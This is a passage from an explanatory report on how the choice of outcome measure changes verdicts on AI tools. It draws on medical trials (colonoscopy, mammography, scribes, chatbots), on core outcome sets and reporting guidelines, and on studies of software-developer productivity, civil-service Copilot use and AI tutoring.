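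If trials had used cancers prevented as their primary outcome from the start, the verdict today would be "not known" instead of "favourable". More recent trials have also weakened the case that AI improves detection. Hsu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Computer-Assisted Colonoscopy in High–Adenoma Detection Rate Settings in a High-Risk Population*, randomised 1,356 people at hospitals whose doctors already found many adenomas, and showed only that colonoscopy with the software was no worse than colonoscopy without it. Detection rose significantly in just one subgroup, people with blood in their stools. Most of the extra adenomas in that subgroup were tiny, but they still led to more frequent check-ups. In people with Lynch syndrome, an inherited condition that greatly raises the risk of bowel cancer, AI did not significantly improve detection at expert centres, according to the AGA's *AI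 assistance does not improve adenoma detection in Lynch syndrome, trial finds*.

Some evidence on cancers comes from outside trials. Researchers compared US patient records from 2015–2019, before the software was common, with records from 2022–2025, and found fewer cancers between colonoscopies in the later period (HMP Global Learning Network, *AI-Assisted Colonoscopy Linked to Higher Adenoma Detection and Lower Interval CRC*). This is weak evidence about the software because the researchers compared two periods, not patients with and without AI, so other improvements over that time could explain the result.

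### An effect that nobody had planned to measure

The trials measured how well doctors perform with the software, but not how the same doctors perform when it is off. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examined performance without the software at four Polish centres that had joined a trial called ACCEPT. From late 2021, the software automatically switched on for some days and off for others. The researchers used past records from 19 doctors, who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, to compare colonoscopies done without AI before and after the software arrived.

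The doctors' unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648). The 95% confidence interval for the drop runs from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that they had expected a small effect at most. They suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the software and looked less carefully without it.

If they are right, many of the earlier trials may have overstated the benefit. After the Polish centres introduced the software, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients when they used AI and 22.4% when they didn't, so a trial run in those months would have measured a gain of about 3 points. But the rate with AI was about 3 points lower than the same centres' rate before the software arrived, a difference that could be due to chance. Randomisation can't prevent this problem if the same doctors treat both groups and the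 software changes how they work. A trial would need to record how each doctor performed before the software arrived, or assign some doctors to work without it throughout.

The study was observational, and much else changed during those months. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. They carried out 795 colonoscopies in the first period and 1,382 in the second, so the doctors may have been busier. A rushed doctor would probably withdraw the camera faster, but the researchers couldn't check this because nobody had recorded withdrawal times. The largest falls were at the two centres that had started with the highest rates, which one would also expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.

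If Budzyń and colleagues had chosen advanced adenomas per colonoscopy as their primary outcome, they would have reported no loss of skill, because the number hardly changed, from 0.062 before to 0.063 after. That result is not reassuring, because advanced adenomas are so rare that the confidence interval would allow a fall or a rise of about half. Doubts about whether small adenomas matter weaken the case that doctors do harm by missing them, as well as the case that the software helps by finding them.

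Other evidence of deskilling is limited. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of deskilling in only one study. Researchers in Norway have since run a prospective trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, which counts colonoscopies that find a polyp of at least 5 mm. Norway's national registry uses this measure as a proxy for the adenoma detection rate, which is itself a proxy for cancers prevented.

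### Mammography: what an interval cancer adds

The Swedish MASAI trial used a measure closer to what patients feel. In ordinary breast screening in Sweden, two radiologists read every mammogram. In the trial's AI group, software scored each mammogram for risk, and the score determined whether one or two radiologists read it. The software also marked suspicious areas, as Lund University's *AI support breast cancer screening fewer missed cancer cases* explains.

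Gommers, Hernstrom, Josefsson and colleagues (2026) report the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The primary outcome was the rate of *interval cancers*, which are cancers that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. This rate is still a surrogate for deaths from breast cancer, but each interval cancer is itself an illness, usually found because the woman has symptoms.

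The results came out in stages. The first, in 2023, showed that radiologists in the AI group had 44% less reading to do. A later analysis showed that screening with AI found 29% more cancers (Kohli, *AI-Supported Mammography detected more cancers during screening*, 2026). The primary outcome, the rate of interval cancers, followed in January 2026. Among 105,934 women, the rate was 1.55 per 1,000 in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group (HealthDay, *AI-Supported Mammography Screening Noninferior to Double Reading for Interval Cancer Rate*, 2026).

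Kohli describes the result as a 12% reduction in interval cancers. The trial was designed to show that AI was not meaningfully worse, and it did. There were about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. With numbers that small, the data are compatible with anything from about 35% fewer interval cancers with AI to about 18% more.

The three measures agree in direction, so the verdict doesn't change, but the size of the apparent benefit to women depends heavily on which one is used. In the group without AI, screening caught 73.8% of the cancers that came to light, according to epocrates, a reference service for clinicians. With 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, that implies screening found about 5.0 cancers per 1,000. AI-supported screening found 29% more, or about 6.4. That is an increase of about 1.4 cancers found per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only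 0.2 per 1,000.

At most about one in seven of the extra cancers, then, would have appeared as an interval cancer. Some of the others would have turned up at a later screening, and finding them early may or may not have helped. Some might never have caused trouble, in which case the woman was treated unnecessarily. Sensitivity doesn't distinguish between these cases. With 6.4 cancers found and 1.55 missed, sensitivity rises to 80.5%. If AI had found the same extra cancers without preventing any interval cancers, it would still have risen to 78.4%.

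The next screening round should help show whether the software found cancers earlier or added to overdiagnosis. If it mostly found them earlier, there should be fewer left to find in the AI group. If later rounds find just as many in both groups, it has probably added to overdiagnosis. Nobody yet knows whether the software reduces deaths, but the case for using it is already stronger than the case for AI in colonoscopy, because it cut radiologists' work without more false alarms (specificity was 98.5% in both groups) or a detectable rise in missed cancers. A health service short of radiologists could reasonably adopt it on those grounds, even if it prevents no deaths.

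### Scribes: minutes, exhaustion and errors

An AI scribe listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note, which the doctor checks. The obvious measure is time saved, but a hospital might care more about whether its doctors are less exhausted or whether the notes are correct.

A scribe can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose that a doctor sees 20 patients a day and a scribe saves three minutes of typing for each, which adds up to an hour. If checking each draft takes one minute, the saving drops to 40 minutes. The doctor can save the full hour by not checking, but if one draft in ten contains a serious mistake, two wrong notes then enter patients' records every day. And if the hospital fills the spare time with more appointments, the scribe may raise the hospital's income without making anyone less tired.

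Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine*, pooled studies of clinicians who worked with language models. In the three studies that measured time, clinicians took an average of 0.4 minutes longer with a model, with a confidence interval from about four minutes faster to five minutes slower. Documentation quality improved, but factual error rates were about 26% to 36%. A hospital that put time first would have seen no reason to buy, while one that put quality first might have bought, unless its definition of quality included accuracy. These studies cover more than scribes, and three are too few to settle whether a particular product saves time.

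Burnout is closer to what hospitals want to change, but it is harder to measure fairly. Researchers usually ask doctors how exhausted they feel, and the doctors know whether they have an AI scribe. A doctor who is pleased to get one may report feeling better for that reason alone. A trial that collected all three measures could at least show whether relief came with shorter hours or worse notes.

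### Chatbots and decision support: exam marks or patients?

Most research on language models in medicine has not involved patients. Chen, Alyakin and colleagues (2026) identified 4,609 studies published between January 2022 and September 2025. Of these, 1,704 tested the models on exam-style tasks and 1,857 on simulated scenarios. Only 1,048 used data from real patients, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials.

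Exam questions usually contain the facts needed to answer them, but patients may not mention those facts. A doctor may also ignore a model's correct answer or accept a wrong one. In the one language-model trial that Taj and colleagues found, 50 physicians worked through standardised cases, and access to the model did not improve their diagnostic reasoning. Wang and colleagues found that clinicians working with AI did not always do better than the AI alone. A model's own score is therefore weak evidence of how well doctors will do with it, and even weaker evidence of how their patients will do.

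Chatbots that patients use themselves have a better record. Ceccarelli and colleagues found the most consistent benefits among 22 trials of conversational and adaptive tools, particularly for managing chronic disease, changing habits and keeping to treatment. Some trials used depression questionnaires, which measure something patients feel. But patients know whether they have a chatbot, which could affect their answers. Also, 12 of the 54 trials in the review compared AI with a waiting list or nothing. Beating a waiting list doesn't show that a chatbot is as good as a nurse's phone call. Here the choice of comparison could change the verdict more than the choice of measure.

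Older kinds of decision support can succeed on one measure and not another. In a childhood asthma trial that Jain and colleagues reviewed, doctors reported spending less time going through records, but the trial did not show that the children were better off. In a trial of physiotherapy for muscle and joint pain, patients who received usual care did better on one measure of function.

Patients do sometimes benefit. Taj and colleagues describe a trial of 598 emergency patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, in which software warned staff and alerted a pharmacist. With the software, patients got antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0, and spent an average of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 without it. Ong and colleagues pooled trials of decision support based on heart images or traces and found 26% fewer major events such as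 heart attacks, though they rated the certainty of the evidence across their outcomes as low or very low.

### Is it reasonable to settle for surrogates?

People who defend surrogates point out that deaths and cancers take too many patients and too many years to count, while developers update their software every few months. The size of the problem is easy to calculate. For a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of people needed in each group is roughly:

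n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the shares of people in each group who had the outcome. The next table applies the formula to the colonoscopy figures.

| Primary outcome | Without AI | With AI | People needed in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one adenoma found | 36.7% | 44.7% | 1,200 |
| At least one advanced growth found | 11.5% | 12.7% | 23,000 |
| Bowel cancer within ten years | 0.82% | 0.71% | 200,000 |
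| Death from bowel cancer within ten years | 0.15% | 0.13% | 1,100,000 |

No company will run a ten-year trial of a million people to test one product. Even very large trials can fail to settle whether an intervention reduces deaths. The NordICC trial followed 84,583 people for 13 years to test colonoscopy screening itself. An invitation to a single colonoscopy cut bowel cancers by 19% but did not significantly reduce deaths, according to the AGA's *Colonoscopy screening lowered colorectal cancer incidence 19% over 13 years*. So the defence is right that a regulator who insisted on evidence of fewer deaths would usually get no answer.

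Researchers need not use the easiest surrogate. The 44 colonoscopy trials had about 700 patients each, enough to measure adenomas and little else. A single trial with all 30,000-plus patients could have tested whether AI increased the number of advanced growths doctors found, which is still a surrogate but a much better one. MASAI, which enrolled over 100,000 women, shows that trials this large are possible. It reported each result as it became available, so hospitals and developers could learn about workload without waiting for data on interval cancers, which *ESR Essentials* notes can take years to collect.

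Researchers can also make large trials cheaper by using records that health services already keep. Ong and colleagues include a British trial covering 1.55 million people, which tested whether training general practices to use AI stethoscopes led to more diagnoses of heart failure. It did not. The rate of diagnosis was 6% lower in the practices that had the stethoscopes, with a confidence interval from 14% lower to 2% higher. In a Nigerian trial of 1,195 women, an AI stethoscope had doubled the odds of detecting a weak heart related to pregnancy. The trials involved different patients, but they also tested different things. The Nigerian trial tested whether the stethoscope helped find disease in women whom researchers examined, which is easier than changing what happens across a whole health service.

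Frequent software updates can make surrogates less reliable, as well as making long trials out of date. A ten-year result may describe a product that no longer exists, but the link between a surrogate and the real outcome also comes from slow studies, and an update could weaken that link. For example, a new version that finds many more tiny adenomas would have a better detection rate but might not prevent more cancers. Old results remain useful as long as the new version works in the same way, which someone has to check.

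Surrogate outcomes are most defensible when a tool does little harm and a hospital can easily stop using it if later results are poor. The EU-funded ACCEPT project may eventually supply such results for AI in colonoscopy. According to CORDIS, it aims to find out whether using AI prevents more cancer. But if doctors lose skill while using the software, switching it off will not restore the earlier quality of care.

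## Can patients, clinicians, developers and payers agree on what to measure?

The expert panels that disagreed about AI in colonoscopy had read much the same evidence, but they valued extra check-ups and prevented cancers differently. People with different stakes in a tool may disagree even earlier, when they decide what a study should measure. For a tool that sorts suspicious moles, a patient wants a quick answer and as little worry as possible. A dermatologist cares about missed cancers and how much extra checking the tool creates. The payer wants to know the cost per cancer found, and the developer needs a result before the next version comes out.

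Patients, insurers and researchers do not always agree on which outcomes matter. In *Developing a Core Outcome Set for the Evaluation of Remote Patient Monitoring*, Heilig, Bonten and colleagues (2026) asked 171 people in the Netherlands what matters when patients send health data to a clinic from a distance. They found that 93% of patients rated "perceived safety" as important or very important, compared with five of the eight insurers. Patients' ability to manage their own condition mattered to 88% of patients but only half of the researchers.

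### Why can't reviewers just combine the results?

If every team picks its own outcomes, reviewers struggle to combine the results into a single, more precise estimate. Jabir, Martinengo and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Conversational Agents for Mental Health*, counted 203 instruments, mostly questionnaires, in studies of mental-health chatbots. Of these, 150 were used in only one study each. Researchers cited no evidence of validity for 107 of the 203, and they had created or adapted most of those 107 for their own studies.

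Pooling results is hard even when studies seem to measure the same thing. *Large language model integrations in cancer decision-making*, a 2025 review, covered 56 studies but pooled only 19, partly because the others were too small or lacked data that the reviewers could standardise. One team had graded a chatbot's accuracy on a four-point scale, while another had used a scale from 0 to 1 that also covered completeness. An average of 3.2 on the first scale may not be equivalent to 0.8 on the second, even though 3.2 divided by 4 is 0.8. If the lowest mark on the four-point scale is 1, a score of 3.2 is only 73% of the way from bottom to top. The second score also combines accuracy with completeness, and arithmetic can't separate them.

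*Perioperative Risk Stratification with AI-Powered Chatbots* (2026) excluded one study partly because its F1 score could not be pooled with the other measures. The study's counts of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives would have been more useful for the review.

Shared outcomes would not remove every obstacle to combining studies. *Conversational artificial intelligence compared with orthodontic reference standards for orthodontic information* (2026) did not pool any results, partly because the studies it reviewed used different chatbots, versions and questions as well as different scoring.

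### How do people make a core outcome set?

A *core outcome set* is an agreed minimum list of outcomes that every study in an area should measure and report. According to the COMET Initiative's *About COMET*, using one makes results easier to compare and combine, and researchers can still measure other outcomes. COMET promotes these sets and publishes guidance on making them.

In *Core outcomes for the evaluation of new healthcare programmes* (2025), Harvey, Barenfeld and colleagues followed that guidance in Sweden. Their set of outcomes is for programmes, with or without AI, that treat patients as partners in their care. They started with a list of 65 outcomes from published studies and patients, and cut it to 51 after a pilot. Other teams also interview people at this stage to find outcomes that earlier studies missed.

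The next step was a *Delphi survey*, in which people rate each item separately, see a summary of everyone's ratings, and rate it again. The ratings are anonymous, so senior participants can't sway the others. Patients, health workers, researchers and managers scored each outcome from 1 to 9, where 1–3 meant limited importance, 4–6 important and 7–9 critical. In the first round, 58 people scored the whole list, and participants suggested 13 more outcomes. In the second, participants saw how each group had voted before scoring again, and 46 people finished. Participants moved an outcome between the three importance bands 167 times.

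The organisers should define consensus before they see the ratings, because otherwise they could choose a rule that lets in the outcomes they prefer. Harvey and colleagues counted an outcome as having consensus if at least 70% of participants rated it as critical and no more than 15% rated it as having limited importance.

An outcome can pass this test in one group and fail in another. Suppose 20 patients, 20 dermatologists and 10 payers rate three outcomes for a mole-checking tool.

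| Outcome | Patients (20) | Dermatologists (20) | Payers (10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missed cancers | 19 critical, 0 limited: passes | 20 critical, 0 limited: passes | 9 critical, 0 limited: passes |
| Worry while waiting | 16 critical, 1 limited: passes | 10 critical, 4 limited: fails | 4 critical, 2 limited: fails |
| Cost per cancer found | 14 critical, 4 limited: fails | 9 critical, 3 limited: fails | 9 critical, 0 limited: passes |

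Cost fails among patients because 20% of them give it limited importance, even though 70% rate it critical. Only missed cancers is included in the set if all three groups have to agree, but all three outcomes are included if one group is enough. If the organisers pool the 50 votes, worry fails, with 60% rating it critical. It would have passed with 71% if they had recruited 80 patients who voted in the same proportions.

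In the Swedish project, only eight of the 64 outcomes passed in every group, and these went straight into the set. Seventeen passed in none and were dropped. The other 39 went to a consensus meeting, which accepted 28 of them. Most of the final 36 are therefore there because at least one group considered them critical. That is a reasonable compromise, but 36 outcomes is a lot for a minimum set.

The last step is to choose a measure for each outcome. Two trials that both record anxiety will still be hard to combine if one uses a questionnaire after a week and the other counts prescriptions after a year.

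### Is there a core outcome set for AI?

Work to agree on what to measure has just begun for AI that helps clinicians interpret medical images. *Evaluation of AI-assisted medical image interpretation* (Kuo, Furniss and colleagues, 2026) describes an Oxford-led project on *multi-reader multi-case studies* that runs from June 2026 to July 2028. In these studies, several clinicians interpret the same set of images, typically with and without AI. Many regulators and buyers base their decisions on such studies, but there is no core outcome set for them.

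Such studies usually measure accuracy, but Kuo and colleagues point out that clinicians might notice most of one tool's mistakes and accept most of another's, even if the two tools are equally accurate.

The team plans a literature review and interviews, followed by three Delphi rounds on the 9-point scale. The six groups taking part are patients and the public, clinicians, regulators and policymakers, AI researchers from universities and companies, specialists in research methods, and NHS managers and buyers. The team will hold a final meeting to agree how to define and measure each outcome, and will also record which outcomes nobody yet knows how to measure. Kuo and colleagues list a related ongoing project, CARE, to develop a core outcome set for conversational agents in healthcare.

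The Dutch project on remote monitoring is finished, though remote monitoring need not involve AI. Heilig and colleagues ran three rounds with six groups, who rated items on a 5-point scale. The ratings alone did little to shorten the list, because people tend to rate everything as important. Of 47 items, 33 met the threshold for importance, and in the first round none met the threshold for unimportance. Participants therefore also had to rank the items. To stay on the list, an item had to pass two of three tests: high ratings, a good rank within its own domain (such as health or costs), and a place in the top 25 overall. Twenty-six items passed, and seven experts then met and merged and cut these to 17, plus one recommended extra.

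Agreement was weakest on costs, which accounted for eight of the 12 items that did not reach consensus in the first round. Every item on health, equity and staff experience reached consensus in that round. The finished set lists what to evaluate, but someone still has to turn it into measurable items.

### Can the parties' priorities fit into one score?

Unlike a core outcome set, a *weighted index* ranks outcomes and settles how to trade one against another, by combining several measures into a single score. Liao, Li and colleagues (2026) built one for health chatbots in *Developing a Quality Evaluation Index System for Health Conversational Artificial Intelligence*. In their account, doctors look for complete medical histories and sound advice, patients for useful answers and emotional support, and regulators for data security and control of risks. The index has one main dimension for each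 of these groups.

Experts rated the proposed indicators in two Delphi rounds, and 28 indicators made the final list. The researchers then calculated weights using the *analytic hierarchy process*, which turns experts' judgements of relative importance into numbers that add up to 1. Ethics and compliance received a weight of 0.4781, health consultation capability 0.4112 and user experience 0.1107.

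Suppose chatbot A scores 90 out of 100 for ethics and 65 for consultation, chatbot B scores 70 and 85, and both score 70 for user experience. A's weighted total is higher, at 77.5 to B's 76.2. If the weights for ethics and consultation, the two largest, were swapped, B would lead by 77.2 to 75.8. A chatbot with full marks for ethics and user experience but none for consultation would still score 59 under the original weights, so a buyer would be unwise to rely on the total without setting a minimum score for each dimension.

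The weights also depend on who set them. The experts on the panel needed at least five years' professional experience and either a postgraduate degree or a professional title, so it was not designed to include ordinary patients. User experience, the dimension meant to represent patients, got about a ninth of the total weight, although Liao and colleagues had called for a framework that gives all three dimensions equal weight.

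The experts did not agree closely either. Kendall's W, which ranges from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (identical rankings), was 0.14 to 0.20 in the first round and 0.13 to 0.17 in the second. These values were statistically significant, but that shows only that the experts agreed more than they would have by chance. Four of the ten authors work for a health subsidiary of ByteDance, the company behind one of the chatbots the paper gives as examples. This doesn't prove the weights wrong, but it is a reason to treat them as one panel's opinion.

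### What do authors have to report about outcomes?

Reporting guidelines are checklists of what researchers should disclose. Three of them cover clinical studies of AI at different stages. SPIRIT-AI covers trial plans (Cruz Rivera, Liu and colleagues, 2020, *Guidelines for clinical trial protocols for interventions involving artificial intelligence*). CONSORT-AI covers trial results (Liu, Cruz Rivera and colleagues, 2020, *Reporting guidelines for clinical trial reports for interventions involving artificial intelligence*). DECIDE-AI covers the first small-scale use of a tool in real care (Vasey, Nagendran and colleagues, 2022, *Reporting guideline for the early stage clinical evaluation of decision support systems*).

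| Guideline | What authors should state about outcomes | What they should add because the tool uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| SPIRIT-AI | Each outcome, the variable measured, how they will analyse and summarise it, and when they will measure it | Plans to find and analyse the tool's errors, or a reason for having none |
| CONSORT-AI | The outcomes set in advance, how and when they assessed them, and any later changes with reasons | Results of any error analysis, or a reason for not doing one |
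| DECIDE-AI | Primary and secondary outcomes | Errors and harms, how often users followed the tool's advice, how easy it was to use, how users improved with practice, and changes to the tool during the study |

SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI use the same outcome items as the general guidelines for all trials. The experts who adapted those guidelines for AI added items on other matters, such as the software version, input data and error handling, but they let investigators decide what counts as an error. A trial of colonoscopy software could therefore follow both checklists in full with adenoma detection as its primary outcome.

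Cruz Rivera and colleagues say that they do not aim to prescribe methods in their checklist, and Vasey and colleagues warn against treating compliance with theirs as a sign that a study was well done. The checklists help readers see what a team measured and whether it changed its plans, but only if authors follow them. In *Improving the Usability of Randomized, Controlled Trials of Artificial Intelligence-based Chatbots*, Czere, Holgyesi and Pentek found 28 randomised trials of health chatbots, none of which fully complied with CONSORT-AI. The trials often reported software versions and errors poorly.

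### How much is a consensus worth?

Sceptics can object that a consensus reflects whoever took part. Heilig and colleagues accepted only people who spoke fluent Dutch and had used digital health tools, which ruled out many of the people remote monitoring might exclude. Only four insurers remained by the third round, and none came to the final meeting. In Sweden, both managers withdrew before the consensus meeting, leaving two patients to discuss the list with two researchers acting as moderators and written comments from others. Some experts also take part in several projects. Gary Collins and Alastair Denniston, who are on the Oxford project's management group, also helped to write SPIRIT-AI and DECIDE-AI.

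Adjusting for the size of each group keeps large groups from dominating, but gives each member of a small group more influence. In the Dutch results, each group's percentage counted equally. An item labelled "uncertainty measurements" had the support of 48% of the patients and 100% of the insurers, and its overall score was 73.4%, just below the 75% threshold. If each person had counted equally, the score would have been about 61%. With 56 patients and four insurers, equal weighting gave each insurer 14 times the influence of a patient.

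Organisers can reduce these problems by publishing each group's ratings, as Heilig and colleagues did, so that readers can see who wanted what. The Oxford team also plans separate focus groups with under-served communities. The objection is a good reason to check who took part, but it doesn't justify abandoning the consensus process, because the research team would then usually choose the outcomes by itself, which is narrower still.

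A consensus may also leave out things that matter but are hard to measure. The DECIDE-AI group discussed whether authors should report how far users trust a tool and how well they can interpret its output, but left out both, largely because there was no accepted way to measure them. Vasey and colleagues acknowledge that consensus tends to be conservative. The group also dropped two items on health economics, which many participants saw as a separate kind of evaluation. The middle half of the ratings for those items ran from 2 to 9, almost the whole scale, so some participants must have considered them critical. Payers would probably have been among those most interested in these items.

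A core outcome set can avoid part of this problem, because its makers choose the outcomes first and the instruments afterwards. If the Oxford panel decides that overreliance on AI matters, it can include that in the set and say that nobody has a good measure yet, which would give researchers a reason to develop one. Until they have a way to measure overreliance, though, researchers can't report it in their studies.

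AI may also change faster than the agreements. When experts wrote SPIRIT-AI, they found only seven published trials of medical AI and no published protocols. They left out systems that keep learning during use because they knew of no concrete examples in healthcare. SPIRIT-AI and CONSORT-AI also build on general guidelines from 2013 and 2010, which the *SPIRIT 2025 Statement* and the *CONSORT 2025 statement* have since replaced. The Oxford project will take two years, during which developers may release several updates to the tools it covers.

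Updating a core outcome set also takes considerable time and effort. *Exploring artificial intelligence applications in core outcome set* (2026) examines whether AI could speed up the work. But a new model does not necessarily make an outcome obsolete. Outcomes that describe how doctors work with a tool will probably become outdated first. If software starts to read scans without a radiologist, nobody will need to know how often radiologists overrule it, but patients will still want to know how many cancers it misses.

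## Does the choice of outcome matter as much outside health?

The choice of measure can change conclusions about an AI system as much in software companies, schools, government offices and social media platforms as it does in medicine. In one study, AI tools led programmers to change 17 times as many lines of code but publish only 30% more new versions.

### Software: code written or software used?

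Researchers can count programmers' output at several stages of their work. A *commit* is a saved set of related changes to the code. In a *pull request*, a programmer asks colleagues to review changes and merge them into the shared code. A *release* is a numbered version of the software that is ready to use.

*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It compared developers who adopted an AI tool with similar developers from a year earlier. The tools were autocomplete, which suggests code as the programmer types; interactive agents, which write and edit code alongside the programmer; and autonomous agents, which take a task and work on it alone. The table shows how much each tool added to developers' previous output 21 to 30 weeks after they adopted it.

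| What the researchers counted | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | 228% | 741% | 658% | about 1,600% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | about 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | about 150% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | about 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not estimated | about 30% |

Comparing the 180% rise in commits with the 30% rise in releases is slightly unfair, because the release figure excludes autonomous agents, which cannot publish releases. Without those agents, commits still rose by about 145%, nearly five times as much as releases. Each release may also contain more improvements than before, and the researchers could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads.

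Demirer and colleagues think the gains shrink because people still have to review the code and prepare it for release. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses a formula for a similar problem, that of a researcher who divides the day between coding and other work:

U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1))

U is the gain in the researcher's total output, β is the share of time spent coding before AI, and g is how many times faster coding has become. σ measures how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. Suppose a researcher used to spend half the day coding and AI makes coding ten times as fast.

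| σ | How far extra code can replace other work | Total output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Not at all | 1.8 times as much |
| 0.25 | Very little | 2.0 times |
| 1 | Moderately | 3.2 times |
| 2 | Easily | 5.5 times |

Demirer and colleagues used their own simplified model to estimate a σ of 0.25 for the stages of software production. With that value in METR's formula, this researcher's output could never exceed 2.5 times its old level, however fast the coding became, although a company that measured only the coding would see a tenfold gain.

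More releases may not lead to more use, either. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 and 2024 to about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet Demirer and colleagues found no increase in how much people used each month's new apps during their first three months on iPhones, Android phones or the Chrome browser. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. The new apps may be worse, or people may struggle to find the good ones among so many. For iPhones, the researchers had to count ratings instead of use, so an app that a few people rely on every day would barely register.

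A company's own target can also hide drawbacks. In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double, within a year, the number of pull requests they merged. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 of the company's developers. By April 2026 the average active developer was opening 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 before the announcement.

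He and colleagues checked whether developers had simply cut their work into smaller pieces, as Goodhart's law would lead one to expect. They found that the median pull request had grown from 35 lines to 61. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change did not rise, so there was no sign that developers were undoing more bad work.

The extra work fell on code reviewers, and each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated reviewers filled much of the gap. Reversals are a weak test of whether the drop in human review matters, because they count only faults that someone notices and decides to undo. He and colleagues take the flat reversal rate as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but say that it misses defects, outages and code that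 is hard to maintain.

Even with an agreed measure, the size of the gain depends on the comparison. Output per developer rose 2.09 times, but part of that rise was shared by everyone, including people who were not using the AI tools. When He and colleagues compared developers with their coworkers in the same month, AI accounted for a gain of about 1.5 times. They put its true effect on the company between those two figures.

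### Can people tell how much time they save?

Asking workers how much time AI saves them is much easier than measuring it, but they can be wrong even about whether it saves time. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial at METR with 16 programmers and 246 tasks from projects they knew well. The trial randomly assigned whether the programmer could use AI on each task. The programmers predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

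That result is now out of date, because it describes a small group using the tools of early 2025. METR began a larger trial in August 2025, and its February 2026 update gives the raw results. Ten programmers from the original group took 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Another 47 took 4% less time, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more.

METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who joined held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 hours without it. Others ran several AI agents at once and could not easily say how long each task had taken. Hours per task had been a reasonable measure a year earlier, but it worked less well once the tools changed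 which tasks people chose and how they did them.

Survey estimates of how much AI helps can depend heavily on whether the question asks about speed or value. METR surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. On three questions about the value of their work, the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much with AI.

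Both answers can be honest. Suppose a programmer uses AI to build a chart in one hour that would have taken ten hours by hand, but would not have bothered to make it without AI. The real gain is the value of the chart, which may be very little, rather than the nine hours apparently saved. Epoch AI, a research group, thinks for the same reason that estimates of how long work would have taken without AI overstate the gain in productivity.

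People can also misjudge value. METR looked closely at seven respondents who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could see the public work of two of them and was confident that both had exaggerated. The sample was not representative, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied.

Checking self-reports against records of activity does not necessarily correct them. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 82.3% of the developers surveyed said AI tools had made them more productive. In the study's logs, the amount developers typed also rose, by 587 characters a month among AI users and by 75 among others. The two measures agree, but a developer can type more and feel more productive without finishing anything more useful.

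Office work has the same problem. In 2025 the UK's Government Digital Service reported on a three-month trial in which 20,000 civil servants used Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word and Outlook. Users reported saving an average of 26 minutes a day. If they were right, Copilot saved more than 8,600 hours every working day, or the work of well over 1,000 full-time staff.

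The Department for Business and Trade ran its own evaluation of Copilot in the same months and found no robust evidence that time savings had made the department more productive. When evaluators watched people at work, Copilot users wrote emails and summarised reports faster and better than non-users, but analysed spreadsheets more slowly and less accurately. The two evaluations are compatible, because staff may have saved time and spent it on work that nobody counted, or they may have overestimated the saving. The department could not tell which, partly because productivity was not a main aim of its evaluation and it had collected little data on productivity.

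### Tutoring: practice, satisfaction or learning?

Schools can count how much pupils practise, ask whether they like a tool or test what they have learned. Applying several measures to the same pupils shows most clearly what difference the choice makes. For *Making AI Tutoring Productive*, Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) gave maths software to more than 6,000 middle-school pupils in Hamilton County, Tennessee, and chose at random which of them also got an AI tutor. They required some pupils, chosen separately, to get three questions in a row right before moving on. All the pupils were due to take a short test about a week later.

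| Measure | Effect of the AI tutor | Effect of the three-in-a-row rule |
|---|---|---|
| Questions completed in the first exercise | About 1 fewer | 4.6 more |
| Success during practice | Pupils more often right on the next try after a mistake | Pupils 29 percentage points more likely to get three in a row |
| Test a week later | About 3 points higher on the first exercise's material, for pupils under the rule | No clear gain |

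A school that counted completed questions would keep the rule and drop the tutor. The later test slightly favours the opposite choice, but the three-point gain could easily be due to chance. The rule's best result, that more pupils got three in a row, is also nearly automatic because they had to do so to move on.

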